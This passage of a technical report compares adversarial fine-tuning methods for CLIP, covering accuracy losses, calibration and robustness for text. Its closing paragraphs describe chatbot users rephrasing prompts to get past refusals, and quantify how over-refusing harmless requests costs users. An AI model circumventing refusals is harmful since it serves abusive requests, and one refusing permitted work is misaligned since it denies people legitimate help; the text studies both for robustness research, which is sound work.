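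- **FARE**, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It keeps the vector of the attacked image close to the one that the original CLIP gave the clean image, by minimising the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖². Here φ is the new image encoder and φ₀ the original.

FARE should preserve more of what CLIP has learned, since its target is CLIP's own output. TeCoA only requires the image to match one of the prompts used in training, so it can damage distinctions that aren't needed to choose among those prompts.

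### Losses on new datasets

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with their own, UCAT, in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. They fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with fewer classes, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. The attack limit was 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet.

| Model | Clean accuracy, TinyImageNet | Clean accuracy, other 15 datasets | Robust accuracy, all 16 |
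|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.0% | 64.9% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 71.2% | 42.0% | 28.7% |
| FARE | 41.9% | 53.7% | 2.3% |
| UCAT | 74.5% | 52.8% | 30.6% |

TeCoA raised accuracy on its training dataset and lowered it on all the others. Accuracy fell by 13 points on Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, but by 56 points on Food101, from 83.9% to 28.2%. An average over a few familiar datasets could therefore hide a severe loss on others.

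Some of the robust accuracies are also less impressive than they look. TeCoA's robust accuracy was 46.8% on PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue image contains a tumour. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%, because no attack could change its answer.

FARE lost less accuracy on new datasets, as expected, but it was barely robust in this test. Lu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, trained it with a two-step attack, although FARE normally uses ten steps. They did use ten steps on MS-COCO, whose images show several objects at once. Under an attack with a limit of 1/255, a score for how well the model ranked the correct labels was 29.2 for FARE, 37.3 for TeCoA and 17.7 for the original CLIP. The way Lu and colleagues trained FARE therefore probably explains much of its weakness in the larger test.

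UCAT adds a second term to TeCoA's training loss. Ordinary probabilities depend only on the differences between an image's similarities to the prompts, so they don't change if an attack lowers every similarity by the same amount. UCAT penalises changes in the overall level of similarity as well as in the differences. It raised average clean accuracy over all 16 datasets from 43.8% to 54.2%, so about half of the clean accuracy lost with TeCoA was avoidable. Matching the probabilities alone raised clean accuracy to 45.0%. UCAT also raised robust accuracy slightly. With two other image-and-text models, it still lowered clean accuracy by 8 and 11 points.

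### Calibration after adversarial fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues found that attacks often make the original CLIP less uncertain, even though it is then usually wrong. Standard CIFAR-10 models do the same under PGD. UCAT had the lowest calibration error of the fine-tuned models under AutoAttack. On clean images, it was more uncertain than the original CLIP, much as robust CIFAR-10 models are less confident than standard ones. But it was also less accurate, so its greater uncertainty doesn't by itself mean that it was underconfident.

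Fine-tuning CLIP without attacks also consistently makes it more accurate but increases its calibration error, according to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024). Before fine-tuning, the calibration of CLIP models depends heavily on their training data, and those trained on one set of 80 million web images were worse calibrated than standard classifiers. To isolate the effect of adversarial training on calibration, researchers would have to compare a robust CLIP with one fine-tuned on the same images without attacks. They would need the same comparison for the loss of zero-shot accuracy, part of which may come from fine-tuning on a small dataset.

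### What robustness means for text

A small enough limit on pixel changes preserves a picture's content, but word changes have no comparable measure of size. Replacing "good" with "great" or "bad" in a film review changes one word in either case, but only "bad" reverses the meaning. A threat model for text therefore has to specify which changes are allowed, such as swapping synonyms or misspelling words, and someone has to check that the correct answer stays the same.

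Developers can get around this in training by perturbing the vectors that represent words inside the model. These vectors are continuous, so PGD works on them with an ordinary limit ε. However, a perturbed vector need not correspond to any real word, so resisting such perturbations doesn't guarantee that the model resists changes an attacker can type.

Results for text classifiers differ from those for images. In Raina and colleagues' test on film reviews, PGD training left the classifier's average confidence almost unchanged, whereas it lowers confidence on CIFAR-10. But the training added little robustness, so a more robust text classifier might behave differently.

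With chatbots, the attacker is often the user, who wants the model to answer a request it should refuse. The user can rewrite the whole prompt, so the attack need not resemble any original text. Robustness here means the model keeps refusing harmful requests however the user phrases them. A model that refused everything would be perfectly robust by this definition, so refusals of harmless requests matter as much for chatbots as clean accuracy does for images. If one request in a thousand is an attack, raising the refusal rate on harmless requests from 2% to 4% causes about 20 more wrong refusals for every attack.

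The image results are a poor guide to the drawbacks of adversarial training in language models. Developers usually train a robust CIFAR-10 model on attacked versions of all its training images, whereas they typically train a chatbot to refuse at a late stage, on far less text than they used earlier. Adversarial training at that stage could affect memorisation of the earlier text very differently from how it affects memorisation of images. A direct test would fine-tune one base model on the same requests with and without attacks, then compare the two versions on harmless requests, calibration, unfamiliar tasks, bias and leakage of training data.
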